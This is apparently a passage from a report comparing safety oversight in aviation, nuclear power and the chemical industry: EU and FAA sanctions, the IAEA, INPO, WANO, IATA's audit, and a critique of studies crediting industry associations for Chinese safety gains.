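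### How the United States and the European Union punish weak oversight

The Chicago Convention requires states to recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crew, but only if the state that issued them meets ICAO's minimum standards. Large countries can therefore close their airspace to airlines from countries that supervise them poorly without breaking the treaty, which ICAO has no power to do itself.

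The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, placing countries that meet them in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. When the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines also had to stop selling seats under their own flight numbers on Mexican airlines' flights. These limits applied even to Aeroméxico, which had passed IATA's own audit as a condition of membership. The FAA restored Mexico to Category 1 in September 2023.

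The EU goes further and bans airlines from its airspace. As of November 2026, its Air Safety List bans 154 airlines, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The EU judged only 28 of them individually. The other 126 are listed because they were certified in one of 16 countries whose regulators the EU considers inadequate. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Europejska ogłosiła nową czarną listę linii lotniczych* reports that experts from the member states agreed unanimously on the previous update, in June 2026, using ICAO's standards.

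A countrywide ban punishes good airlines along with bad ones. Since June 2025, the EU has banned every airline certified in Tanzania, including the national carrier. A well-run Tanzanian airline can do little except press its government to hire more inspectors, or lease an aircraft and crew from an airline that the EU accepts. The EU sometimes makes exceptions, as it did for two of Angola's airlines when it banned the rest.

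The bans also put off passengers who could have flown with another airline. In a survey the European Commission published with the June update, only 8% of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, according to WAM's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). But only 12% check the list before they fly, so most of the commercial damage probably comes from the ban itself and from other airlines and travel agents.

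How well these sanctions work depends on how much a country wants access to the market. KT Press, citing the Commission's own account, reports that states under scrutiny often improve their oversight to stay off the list. This is plausible for countries that depend on European tourists. But Kyrgyzstan took 20 years to get its airlines off the list.

Russia is a harder case because the government caused the problem. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its regulator knowingly let airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. The EU put 21 Russian airlines on the list that April. Euro2day's *Μπλόκο σε 21 ρωσικές αεροπορικές εταιρίες από την Κομισιόν* quotes the EU's transport commissioner as insisting that this was a safety decision and not another sanction. The listing made little practical difference because the EU had already closed its airspace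 to Russian airlines, so Russia had no market access left to lose. In June 2026, 22 Russian airlines were still on the list.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA has no equivalent of USOAP. Its main legal instrument for power station safety is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. The parties promise to maintain a high level of safety, and the treaty covers matters such as where plants are built, the money and staff available to run them, and preparations for emergencies. Each government reports on how it has kept these promises, and the other parties review its report.

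The treaty contains no penalties. The World Nuclear Association calls it an "incentive instrument" because it relies on the parties' common interest in safety instead of control and sanctions. In 2017, for the first time, all the parties' national reports became public, which gives outsiders a way to embarrass a government. But each government writes its own report and is unlikely to dwell on its failures.

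The IAEA also publishes detailed safety standards. Zhou and colleagues point out that most of them bind a country only if it writes them into its own law, so enforcement varies greatly. They also note research suggesting that such standards can still influence governments that care about their reputation. An ICAO standard, by contrast, applies unless a government notifies ICAO that its own rules differ.

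Two kinds of IAEA mission check practice on the ground:

- An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines how a power station is run, including its safety culture, radiation protection and emergency planning.
- An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines the national regulator.

Both come only at the government's invitation. In 2025, for example, China invited an IRRS mission. According to China Daily, the team interviewed officials and watched Chinese inspectors at work in a nuclear power plant, a research reactor and a hospital. The IAEA (2025) praised the regulator's progress but noted that its staff had to grow along with the industry. A government that didn't want a shortage of nuclear inspectors pointed out could have avoided the review by not inviting the IAEA. ICAO, by contrast, audits aviation regulators as part of a regular programme, and had audited China's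 a year earlier.

OSART missions are also much rarer than the associations' reviews. The IAEA completed nearly 200 between 1982 and late 2017, or fewer than six a year, while INPO carried out 33 full reviews of American plants in 2006 alone. WANO's reviewers usually examine a plant's daily work in more technical detail, since most of them do the same jobs at other plants. OSART teams compare the plant with standards meant for governments as well as operators. The public can usually read OSART reports, which is their main advantage.

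Japan's case shows how little the IAEA can do about a badly designed system. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to separate its regulator effectively from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Japan had joined the convention, but when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government didn't create an independent regulator until 2012.

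People who want an "IAEA for AI" are often thinking of the agency's safeguards inspectors, who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These inspectors have much stronger legal rights than the agency's safety teams, but those rights do not extend to checking whether a reactor is safe.

### How the public bodies and the associations depend on each other

Governments have to decide how much risk the public should accept, because firms that profit from an activity cannot credibly decide this for everyone else. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly make this decision in nuclear power and aviation and then inspect firms, whereas AI companies have mostly governed themselves. WANO and INPO try to get nuclear operators to exceed the minimum standards that governments set, while IATA mainly checks that airlines meet them.

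In aviation, the public and private audits share much of their content because IOSA draws on ICAO's annexes. ICAO also encourages governments to use IOSA. IATA benefits from standards that governments have already accepted, and ICAO benefits from a check on whether airlines follow them, which its own audits of governments can show only indirectly.

ICAO has tried to connect the audits more closely. By November 2024 its working group had mapped industry audit programmes onto the areas that USOAP covers, so that ICAO could use their results. It also proposed that the organisations that audit states pool their findings. Although the participants had the same aim, they raised legal and technical objections to sharing confidential findings, and after two meetings they went back to sharing information with ICAO separately.

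Neither audit could replace the other. An IOSA auditor can check an airline's training but not the national air traffic control service, the runways or the accident investigators. States score lowest on accident investigation, at 56%. Airlines need the investigators' reports to learn from other airlines' accidents, but many reports come late or never appear. Asian Aviation reports that IATA "continues to remind governments of their obligations", but IATA has no way to make them comply.

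Public and private bodies have even closer ties in American nuclear power, as INPO's dealings with the NRC over unreported violations and staff training show. WANO would have to reach similar understandings with dozens of regulators, some of which might not keep its reports secret.

### Whether self-regulation needs a public threat

Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, that INPO's authority rested partly on the NRC, which could punish a utility that ignored its peers. The Peach Bottom power station fits his argument, because INPO's warnings achieved little until the NRC shut it down.

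A government can threaten a whole industry with stricter regulation, which gives firms a reason to form an association. It can also threaten to punish a particular firm, which gives that firm a reason to take the association's advice. American utilities faced both kinds of threat after Three Mile Island.

WANO seems to be a counterexample, because no international body could punish its members. It wasn't set up to help enforce a treaty either, since the Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force seven years after WANO was founded. Every operator joined anyway and accepted reviews, and after Fukushima the members agreed to more frequent ones. Fear of an accident at another operator's plant was apparently enough to persuade them.

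But WANO's members still had national regulators. Each operator needed a licence from its government, which in many countries also owned the operator. WANO therefore shows that an association can work without an international enforcer, but does not show that it can work without any enforcer. It has also had most success in getting operators to join and to open their plants to reviewers. It is harder to know whether they then carry out expensive recommendations. One could compare how often operators do so under strong and weak regulators, but WANO keeps the information secret.

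Fukushima does not settle whether an industry association needs a strong regulator behind it. WANO had reviewed the plant, but its reviews did not then cover the height of a sea wall, so its reviewers had no warning for a stronger regulator to enforce. Japan's regulator was too close to the industry, however, so one could still argue that WANO failed for lack of a public threat. Japan's nuclear industry seems to have concluded that it needed more discipline from both its regulator and its own association. In 2012, the year the new regulator began work, the industry announced a new association modelled on INPO, with greater authority than the old one.

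In aviation, commercial pressure partly replaces the threat of government action, because many airlines want their partners to have passed IOSA. Airlines that fly only domestically, or that already expect to lose their foreign partners, can ignore this pressure. Foreign regulators also have little power over them, so their safety depends mainly on their own government. Nuclear operators face less of this pressure, so a nuclear association has more need of a regulator that will deal with the few operators who ignore their peers.

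## Whether the associations made the industries safer

Flying and nuclear power have both become much safer since the associations began inspecting their members. Airlines that have passed IATA's audit have fewer accidents than airlines that have not. It is harder to tell how much of this the associations caused, because aircraft, reactors and regulators improved over the same years, and safe airlines pass the audit more easily than dangerous ones.

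### How much safer the industries became

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal airline accidents fell by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Accidents of all kinds fell from 1.61 per million flights in 2016 to 1.32 in 2025. The real decline in all accidents is probably larger, because IATA generally counts damage as an accident once repairs cost more than $1 million and has not raised this threshold since 2005, so inflation brings in increasingly minor damage.

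Deaths vary too much from year to year to judge safety by a single year. Accidents killed 72 people on board in 2023 and 394 in 2025, when two crashes caused 77% of the deaths.

These figures also start too late to show what happened when IOSA was new, and flying had been getting safer for decades before IOSA existed.

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to give a meaningful yearly rate, so the nuclear industry relies on substitutes, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Most of these shutdowns happen because equipment has failed or somebody has made a mistake, and the reactor's safety systems then have to work. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the American industry's lobbying organisation, gives yearly totals that include both automatic shutdowns and those that operators started.

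| Year | Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 |
| 1993 | 173 |
| 1998 | 80 |
| 2003 | 113 |
| 2008 | 71 |
| 2013 | 69 |
| 2018 | 44 |

The United States had roughly 100 reactors throughout, so the average fell from more than 2.5 shutdowns per reactor a year to less than 0.5. The total for 2003 includes nine reactors that shut down when a blackout hit the north-east.

Progress seems to have stalled since then. There were an estimated 44 shutdowns a year in 2020–2025, compared with an average of 43 in 2017–2019. The estimate is based on NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a website for nuclear workers, which lists 779 shutdowns since 2011, including 19 so far in 2026. It subtracts those 19 and NEI's counts for the years up to 2019, assuming that the two sources match for those years, as they do for 2013.

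The weaker American plants improved along with the rest. INPO combines its indicators into a single index, and NEI found that plants at the lower quartile now score better than the median plant did in 2006.

NEI also estimated how much the risk of a serious accident had fallen. It ran the NRC's computer models of six common plant designs with failure rates from before the mid-1990s reforms and again with recent ones. The estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8. For one design, it fell from about once in 10,000 years of operation to once in 69,000. However, such models assume that the plant complies with all the regulations, so they would not have accounted for the operators who slept in the control room at Peach Bottom.

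### Registered airlines compared with the rest

Every commercial nuclear operator belongs to WANO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. Some airlines do not belong to IATA, and each year IATA publishes a comparison of their safety records with those of its members.

| Accidents per million flights | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| IOSA registry, 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| IOSA registry, 2021–2025 | 0.92 | 2.40 |
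| IATA membership, 2025 | 0.72 | 3.09 |

IATA treats the gap as evidence that its audit works. Its safety fact sheet says the figures demonstrate the "positive results of IOSA", and its *Annual Review 2026* (2026) says they reaffirm the importance of global standards. But IATA is a trade association promoting its own programme, and the review also calls the 2025 accident rate of 1.32 an improvement on the lower five-year average of 1.27.

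The gap could exist even if the audit did nothing, because safer airlines may be more likely to register. Statisticians call this selection. In an invented example, airlines make 40 million flights a year. Rich airlines with modern jets make 30 million of them, with 0.8 accidents per million flights, and poor airlines with older aircraft make the other 10 million, with 3 accidents per million. The audit doesn't change how any of them fly, but most of the rich airlines pass it and most of the poor ones don't try.

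| | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Flights by rich airlines | 28 million | 2 million |
| Flights by poor airlines | 2 million | 8 million |
| Expected accidents | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Accidents per million flights | 0.95 | 2.56 |

This useless audit produces almost exactly the gap that IATA reported for 2025.

IATA's own data show that unregistered airlines, unlike registered ones, mainly fly turboprops, propeller aircraft that are usually smaller than jets. Turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, while jets had 0.98. Comparing only jets narrows the gap but does not close it. IATA's members had 0.78 jet accidents per million flights over the same period. If they made four-fifths of all jet flights, the other airlines' rate would be about 1.8. But even among jet operators, IATA's members may fly newer aircraft, use better airports and have stricter regulators.

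Geography does not explain the whole gap either. In 2025 African airlines outside IATA had 22.6 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.6 for IATA's African members. European non-members also had a higher rate than members (1.96 compared with 0.92), but in the Asia-Pacific region non-members had a lower rate (0.50 compared with 1.08). These regional figures are all based on very few accidents, with only seven in Africa that year.

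Deaths are an even less reliable measure, because the comparison between IATA members and other airlines can reverse from one year to the next. IATA calculates a "fatality risk", which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights. In 2024 this was 0.08 per million flights for members and zero for other airlines. In 2025 it was 0.07 for members and 0.48 for other airlines.

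A better test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit. IATA's membership deadlines make this possible, because they forced many airlines to take an audit they had been putting off. If IOSA works, these latecomers' accident rates should have fallen faster after 2007 than those of airlines already on the registry. But there were only about 100 latecomers, and they would have had few accidents in any year, so the test might miss a real effect.

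### Other reasons why safety improved

Modern aircraft warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground or another aircraft. In 2025 IATA recorded only one accident in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. That aircraft was an Antonov An-24, a Soviet turboprop that went out of production in the 1970s. Airports contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025, and IOSA's auditors do not inspect runways.

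Nuclear power's safety gains also have several possible explanations besides INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, just as INPO was starting work, so timing alone cannot distinguish their effects. The averages may also have improved because some of the worst plants closed. NEI checked this for the NRC's indicators since 2000 and found that leaving out the closed plants barely changed the averages. But that check does not cover the steepest fall in shutdowns, which came before 2000, or the closure of several older reactors in the 1990s.

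Economic reform is a weaker explanation for the early fall in unplanned shutdowns. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, plant owners could no longer count on passing their costs on to customers, so they had more reason to keep their plants running. But shutdowns had already fallen by about two-thirds when utilities started selling reactors to competitive power companies in about 1999, though some managers may have prepared for competition before then.

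NEI credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and "risk-informed" regulation, which directs effort to the equipment whose failure would be most dangerous. NEI meant its estimate of core damage to show the benefit of this kind of regulation. But a comparison of old and new failure rates also includes the effects of everything else that made equipment more reliable, including INPO's work.

Some evidence for INPO is more direct. NEI attributes part of the fall in shutdowns to INPO's campaign against components whose failure alone can shut down a reactor. This is plausible, because finding such components is the kind of work INPO does well, but NEI does not say how many shutdowns the campaign prevented. David Victor, a member of INPO's advisory board, says in the Los Angeles Times that INPO has made the industry safer and more profitable, but he gives no data.

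### Tests of the chemical industry's programme

Researchers can separate these causes more easily in the American chemical industry, because many companies never joined its Responsible Care programme. Two studies of the programme, one on pollution and one on accidents, reached different conclusions.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined pollution from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996 to test whether companies in Responsible Care had cleaned up faster than the rest. Each plant had to report its toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

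Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the programme was very successful.

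Unlike in the airline example, companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they needed its good name more. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, and contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which had the NRC's backing.

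However, emissions are a poor measure of whether a plant will explode. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. At first sight the programme looks harmful. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12, according to their slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

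But members might have had more dangerous plants to begin with. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that made companies more likely to join but didn't directly affect accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so the programme's pollution rules demanded little extra from companies that emitted a lot of them. Companies usually cut them by burning or absorbing the gases before release, which does little to prevent explosions or falls. If the share affects accidents only through membership, researchers can use it to estimate how membership affects accidents.

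By this method, the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%. That seems implausibly large, because it implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate among non-members. The slides also show that the result was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and that the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30%. This is easier to believe, although matching cannot correct for differences that the researchers did not measure.

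If Responsible Care did reduce accidents, King and Lenox's conclusion about penalties is too strong. The programme did not require outside certification until 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, four years after Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data end. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that companies gain from preventing accidents, which cost them money in damage and insurance, but gain little from cutting pollution that the law allows. An association may therefore need less force when its members already have good reasons to do what it asks. Nuclear operators have such reasons to prevent equipment failures that stop a reactor, but not to pay for a sea wall that they will probably never need.

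### Accidents that the associations did not prevent

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, was holding the water in. If it had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water. The lid had been corroding for years, and staff had left acid deposits on it after earlier refuelling shutdowns.

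The plant's owner belonged to INPO, but neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors made the owner clean and examine the lid in time. Because INPO keeps its evaluations private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its reviewers missed the deposits or saw them and failed to get the owner to act. At Peach Bottom, INPO had at least recognised that the plant was badly run.

Davis-Besse also shows the limits of the shutdown figures, because a reactor can run smoothly for months while its lid corrodes. American reactors had 73 unplanned shutdowns in 2002, fewer than in any earlier year in NEI's series.

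The most important warning at Fukushima Daiichi came from the operator's own engineers, who estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, which had defences against waves of about 6 metres. The company asked for further studies and did not raise the defences before the tsunami of March 2011. WANO's reviewers had visited the plant to see how people ran it, but WANO did not then ask them to check the hazards it was built to withstand. Their reports are private, so it is unclear whether they noticed anything else that mattered, such as poor preparation for losing all electrical power.

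WANO's commission on the accident, made up of 14 senior executives from 12 countries, also proposed ways to strengthen and restructure WANO. The executives apparently had doubts about the association as well as the Japanese operator.

Registered airlines have fatal crashes too. Air India Flight 171, operated by an IATA member, crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. UPS, another member, lost a cargo aircraft on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, that November. Registered airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents, but they also made about 80% of the flights, so these figures do not show that the audit failed. IATA put the Air India crash in a residual category, used mainly for accidents it has too little information to classify. Only a full investigation can show whether an auditor could have found the cause.

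### How much credit the associations deserve

INPO has the strongest claim to have made its members safer. It worked directly on the causes of unplanned shutdowns, and its members were under pressure to listen. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents even with much less pressure. INPO and the NRC probably both deserve substantial credit for the fall in shutdowns, but nobody has a good way to divide it between them. Whether INPO has prevented a major accident is guesswork. The United States has had no core meltdown at a commercial plant since 1979, but the industry's modern reactors had had only one up to then, which is too few to reveal a trend.

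The case that WANO made nuclear power safer is weaker, because it has less power over its members and publishes less about them. In 2019 INPO's president told the US Senate that, by WANO's measures, American plants performed better than any other country's. All the other countries' operators belong to WANO too, so membership cannot explain the difference. INPO's stricter methods might explain it, but so might the NRC or the Americans' long experience.

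Airlines registered with IOSA tend to be safer, so registration helps an airline choose a code-share partner even if the audit has never prevented an accident. But a government deciding whether to require the audit for every airline needs to know whether the audit itself makes airlines safer, and IATA's comparison cannot show this.

WANO could do much more to show whether it has made nuclear power safer, by letting independent researchers use its peer reviews. It has completed more than 1,000 and has used them to develop indicators that can give early warning of serious problems, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Researchers could compare plants that carried out WANO's recommendations with similar plants that did not, to see whether the advice prevents problems.

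## How Chinese nuclear operators and airlines raised their standards

An American utility that ignored INPO had to worry about its insurers, its board and an independent regulator. Chinese nuclear operators and airlines faced different pressures, because the state owns most of the large firms in both industries and employs the officials who regulate them. The political scientist John Yasuda, interviewed in *China's Policy Failures*, says that an authoritarian system has "no notion of an independent regulator". Both industries nevertheless achieved good safety records. Ding and Li, in a study accepted for publication in January 2026, argue that WANO and IATA deserve much of the credit. Yasuda gives most of the credit in aviation to the government's regulator.

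### What Ding and Li studied

Ding and Li examine nuclear power and aviation, where safety improved a great deal, and more briefly the chemical industry, where the gains were modest. They draw on interviews, 263 recorded international engagements and 157 reports on WANO's work.

They test whether the associations acted as reputation collectives, which help weak firms instead of shutting them out. If so, foreign firms should have wanted Chinese firms as members even when the Chinese firms' safety was poor. The associations should also have compared members mainly in private and worked to raise the standards of those that lagged.

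None of the interviews was with a Chinese practitioner, which is a serious gap because Ding and Li want to know why Chinese managers changed their practices. A foreign reviewer can describe the advice a plant received, but only people at the plant know whether they would have made the same change anyway because head office or the regulator had demanded it. Written records of visits do not depend on memory, but they show only that a visit took place, not what the plant did differently afterwards.

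### WANO and the Chinese nuclear plants

In 1987, the year operators began planning WANO, China was invited to take part. Its first nuclear power station, Qinshan, did not start up until 1991. The invitation makes more sense as a way to reach new operators before they have an accident than as a reward for good performance.

After an incident in 1998, Qinshan adopted a plan to reach the WANO median. China had only three power reactors at the time, so Qinshan's managers would have learned very little by comparing Chinese plants with one another. WANO's indicators gave them a target that half the world's plants had already reached. The plan is good evidence that the managers used WANO's figures, but weaker evidence that WANO caused any improvement, because a plant that has just had an incident has strong reasons to reform, and its results would probably have recovered somewhat from a bad year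 anyway.

WANO's reviewers visited the Ningde plant, in Fujian province, before it started up. Such visits matter especially in China because so many of its crews are new. By mid-2019 the country had 47 reactors operating and 11 under construction, according to Zhou and colleagues. It could not have staffed them all with people who had spent years at Qinshan. The benefit of a pre-startup visit is hard to measure, though, because a new plant has no earlier record for comparison.

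The evidence for Ding and Li's theory is most ambiguous on private comparison. A ranking of plants became public in 2012, and its publishers then withdrew it. The theory explains this well, since a public ranking could harm every plant's reputation. But ordinary official secrecy would have led to the same result, because Chinese authorities restrict a great deal of information for reasons unrelated to WANO, and the Fukushima accident the year before had probably made them more cautious about nuclear power.

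Ding and Li count 29 WANO review activities in China between 2016 and 2018 and only 3 IAEA missions, so Chinese operators dealt with WANO more often. But the count does not measure how much good each visit did. One IAEA mission that persuaded the government to hire more inspectors could do more good than several WANO follow-ups. The count also leaves out inspections by the Chinese regulator, which is more likely than the IAEA to deserve credit for the higher standards.

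### How good the nuclear record is

Ding and Li measure the plants' progress by the share of their performance indicators that are better than what WANO calls the advanced level. For example, if a country has 40 reactors and reports ten indicators for each, and 200 of the 400 figures are better than the advanced level, its share is 50%. If the advanced level marks the best quartile, a country with average plants would have a share of about 25%.

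This measure is demanding because the level rises as plants elsewhere improve. But it is a poor guide to the weakest plant, which matters most for a shared reputation. In the example, a reactor that did badly on all ten indicators would lower the country's share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The operators also report the figures themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them. In *Nuclear Safety in China*, a 2019 white paper reproduced by China Daily, the government promises to release information about incidents and accidents promptly, but Ding and Li found that disclosure of incidents is restricted. Outside researchers therefore cannot easily compare a plant's good indicators with a full list of its incidents.

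The absence of a serious accident is also weak evidence. WANO's *Pursue Excellence and Exceed Limits for a Brighter Future*, an article about the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, describes the country's safety record as "closely related to WANO's support". It adds that the corporation's power company has operated safely for 235 reactor years, with 25 reactors running and 8 under construction. Both the corporation and WANO have an interest in this account. Even if it is accurate, 235 reactor years is a short time. A fleet that damaged a reactor core an average of once every 1,000 reactor years would be dangerous, with a rate about ten times NEI's estimate for one older American design before the reforms of the 1990s. It would still have a 79% chance of operating for 235 reactor years without such an accident.

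### The state's part in nuclear safety

WANO's practices reach Chinese plants largely through the government. Zhou and colleagues describe the route:

- The National Nuclear Safety Administration, which licenses and supervises the plants, builds practices that WANO and the IAEA encourage into its own requirements.
- A national database collects reports of incidents from power stations and research reactors, along with lessons from abroad. Operators, the regulator and its technical advisers all use it.
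- Bulletins based on these reports can lead plants to retrain their staff or change their procedures.

After Fukushima, Japan's nuclear operators founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which turns WANO's expectations into points its reviewers can check. If a plant keeps falling behind, the institute can urge the operator to ask for help. In China, by contrast, the regulator does much of this work, so a practice that other operators first recommended can become a legal duty.

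This account is consistent with Ding and Li's evidence that WANO was very active in China, but it complicates the lesson. WANO may have supplied the knowledge and benchmarks while the state made sure plants acted on them. Brandt and Rawski (2019) reach a similarly mixed view in their chapter on the Chinese nuclear industry. They were surprised both by how much initiative companies took in an industry the government seems to dominate and by the strength of safety oversight.

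Zhou and colleagues rely mostly on official documents, which describe how the system should work. They acknowledge that Chinese organisations may vary in how well they turn lessons from incidents into training. In 2025, the IAEA advised that the regulator's staff should grow with the industry. The same advice applies to WANO, because every new Chinese reactor adds to the number of reviews for which WANO must borrow staff.

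### IATA and the Chinese airlines

The incident rate at Chinese airlines fell 85%, from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008. For an airline flying 100,000 hours a year, that would be a drop from about 18 incidents a year to about 3.

Ding and Li link this improvement to IATA, which made an agreement with China's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). Chinese airlines also adopted the IOSA audit early, while about half of IATA's members waited until 2007, the deadline year. The early start suggests that somebody in China wanted the audit for its own sake. It is less clear whether that was the airlines or the CAAC, since the airlines are largely state-owned and the CAAC had its own agreement with IATA.

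Foreign partners gave China another reason to improve. New York University's Marron Institute notes that the Chinese authorities knew the US Federal Aviation Administration might press American airlines not to work with Chinese partners that had poor safety records. This incentive is closer to that of a certification club than a reputation collective, because a Chinese airline that could prove it was safe stood to gain business even if other Chinese airlines remained dangerous.

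### The case for the regulator

Yasuda's *Explaining Policy Failure in China* attributes the turnaround mainly to the CAAC. A series of air disasters had convinced China's leaders that they could not tolerate further lapses. From the mid-1990s the CAAC took control back from local governments and became the only regulator of civil aviation. Yang Yuanyuan, who led it from 2002 to 2007, tried out new safety programmes and often decided personally whether to continue them. These programmes included pilot training with help from Boeing and foreign airlines, checklists for pilots and ground staff, and crash-site inspections by international bodies.

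Yang also deliberately slowed the industry's growth by closing routes, shutting airports and delaying aircraft deliveries. The CAAC warned airlines that they would lose their licences if they did not meet the new standards. IATA had no power to take any of these measures.

According to the Marron Institute, China's leaders held Yang accountable for reaching safety goals but gave him wide discretion over how to do it, including the power to fire ineffective regulators. The 2008 Beijing Olympics gave him a deadline. His staff already had a set of rules to enforce, ICAO's binding standards.

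Yasuda has interviews of a kind that Ding and Li lack. He conducted over 200 on aviation, finance and food safety between 2013 and 2019, and those on aviation included former CAAC officials, airline executives and pilots. Former officials may give their own agency too much credit, though, and Yasuda was mainly trying to explain why the CAAC later failed to reduce flight delays, not to measure what had made flying safer. In the interview he gave, he accepts that Boeing, Airbus and a consortium of airlines helped. His disagreement with Ding and Li is therefore mainly about who mattered most, rather than who took part.

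### Timing, new aircraft and unreported incidents

The order of events does not favour either explanation clearly.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Chinese airlines have 183.3 incidents per million flight hours |
| Late 1990s | Crash rates remain high, according to the Marron Institute |
| 2002 | Yang becomes head of the CAAC |
| 2003 | The first airline in the world joins the IOSA registry |
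| 2006 | IATA makes IOSA a condition of membership |
| 2007 | Yang leaves the CAAC |
| 2008 | The rate is 28.4 incidents per million flight hours |

If the incident rate had fallen by a constant percentage, about 12.5% a year, it would have reached about 55 in 2003. More than four-fifths of the improvement would have come before any airline joined the IOSA registry, and more than three-quarters before Yang took office. The actual decline was surely less smooth, and the high crash rates of the late 1990s suggest that much of the progress came later. But Yasuda himself says in the interview that China was a world leader in aviation safety by the early 2000s. If so, neither IOSA nor Yang can explain most of the change, although IATA's earlier contacts and the CAAC's earlier reforms could.

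New aircraft probably account for some of the drop in the incident rate. A fast-growing airline industry buys many aircraft, so its fleet becomes younger and safer on average. This would have lowered the rate even if the CAAC and IATA had not changed how they checked the airlines. But rapid growth also brings inexperienced crews, which may be why Yang tried to slow it.

Comparing each Chinese airline before and after its first IOSA audit would help to separate these causes. The airlines all had the same regulator and ICAO standards, but they presumably did not all pass IOSA in the same year. This comparison would need incident figures for each airline.

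Another weakness of the incident figures is that they depend on people reporting what went wrong. Boeing's chief adviser in China told Yasuda in 2013 that pilots there did not raise problems because they expected to lose their jobs if they did. If pilots had hidden half of all incidents in both 1994 and 2008, the true fall would still be 85%. The figure would overstate the fall only if pilots had hidden a larger share in 2008, which they may have done if they became more afraid as the CAAC became stricter. Crashes are much harder to hide, and Yasuda says that these fell dramatically too.

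Yasuda found a similar attitude among food safety officials. He asked them whether they would close a factory that had a 20% chance of causing a food safety incident, then raised the figure to 40%, 60% and 80%. Each time they wanted to know whether the factory had actually produced bad food. Peer reviewers, by contrast, look for weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. If Chinese plant managers and pilots were used to officials who acted only after something had gone wrong, foreign colleagues may have offered them a kind of scrutiny that their own regulators did not. This gives Ding and Li's argument some support, although food officials may not be typical of regulators in more technical industries.

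The CAAC's approach also contributed to delays, which averaged 43 minutes in China compared with 27 worldwide. One retired airline executive told Yasuda that controllers kept aircraft about three minutes apart instead of 90 seconds. Controllers were encouraged to try other ways of sequencing landings, but they didn't because they feared dismissal if an experiment went wrong. The armed forces, which control at least 70% of the airspace, caused many of the delays. But some of China's air safety may come from flying fewer aircraft than the system could handle, which an airline association would have little reason to recommend.

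### Chemicals, and the cases nobody chose

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, also came to China, but Ding and Li find only modest gains there, much as its mixed results in the United States would suggest. Chemical producers have no code-share partners to satisfy, and foreign colleagues do not visit their plants every few years. The industry also has many small producers, which are harder for an association to reach than a few dozen nuclear plants or airlines. These differences could plausibly explain the weaker result, but one case cannot show which of them matters.

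The chemical case adds some variety to Ding and Li's evidence, but safety improved in all three of their industries. They don't include a case where an association worked hard with Chinese firms and achieved nothing, so it is hard to tell how often such work succeeds. If an association tried in ten industries and succeeded in three, a researcher who studied only those three would overestimate its success rate.

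Yasuda compares aviation with food safety, where regulators also received more money, staff and legal authority, yet unsafe food remained a problem. Yasuda blames poor coordination among the many agencies and local governments involved, whereas the CAAC was the only agency regulating aviation. But China has between 200 million and 300 million farmers, most of them working tiny plots, and no association could have audited them all either. The contrast therefore fits both explanations.

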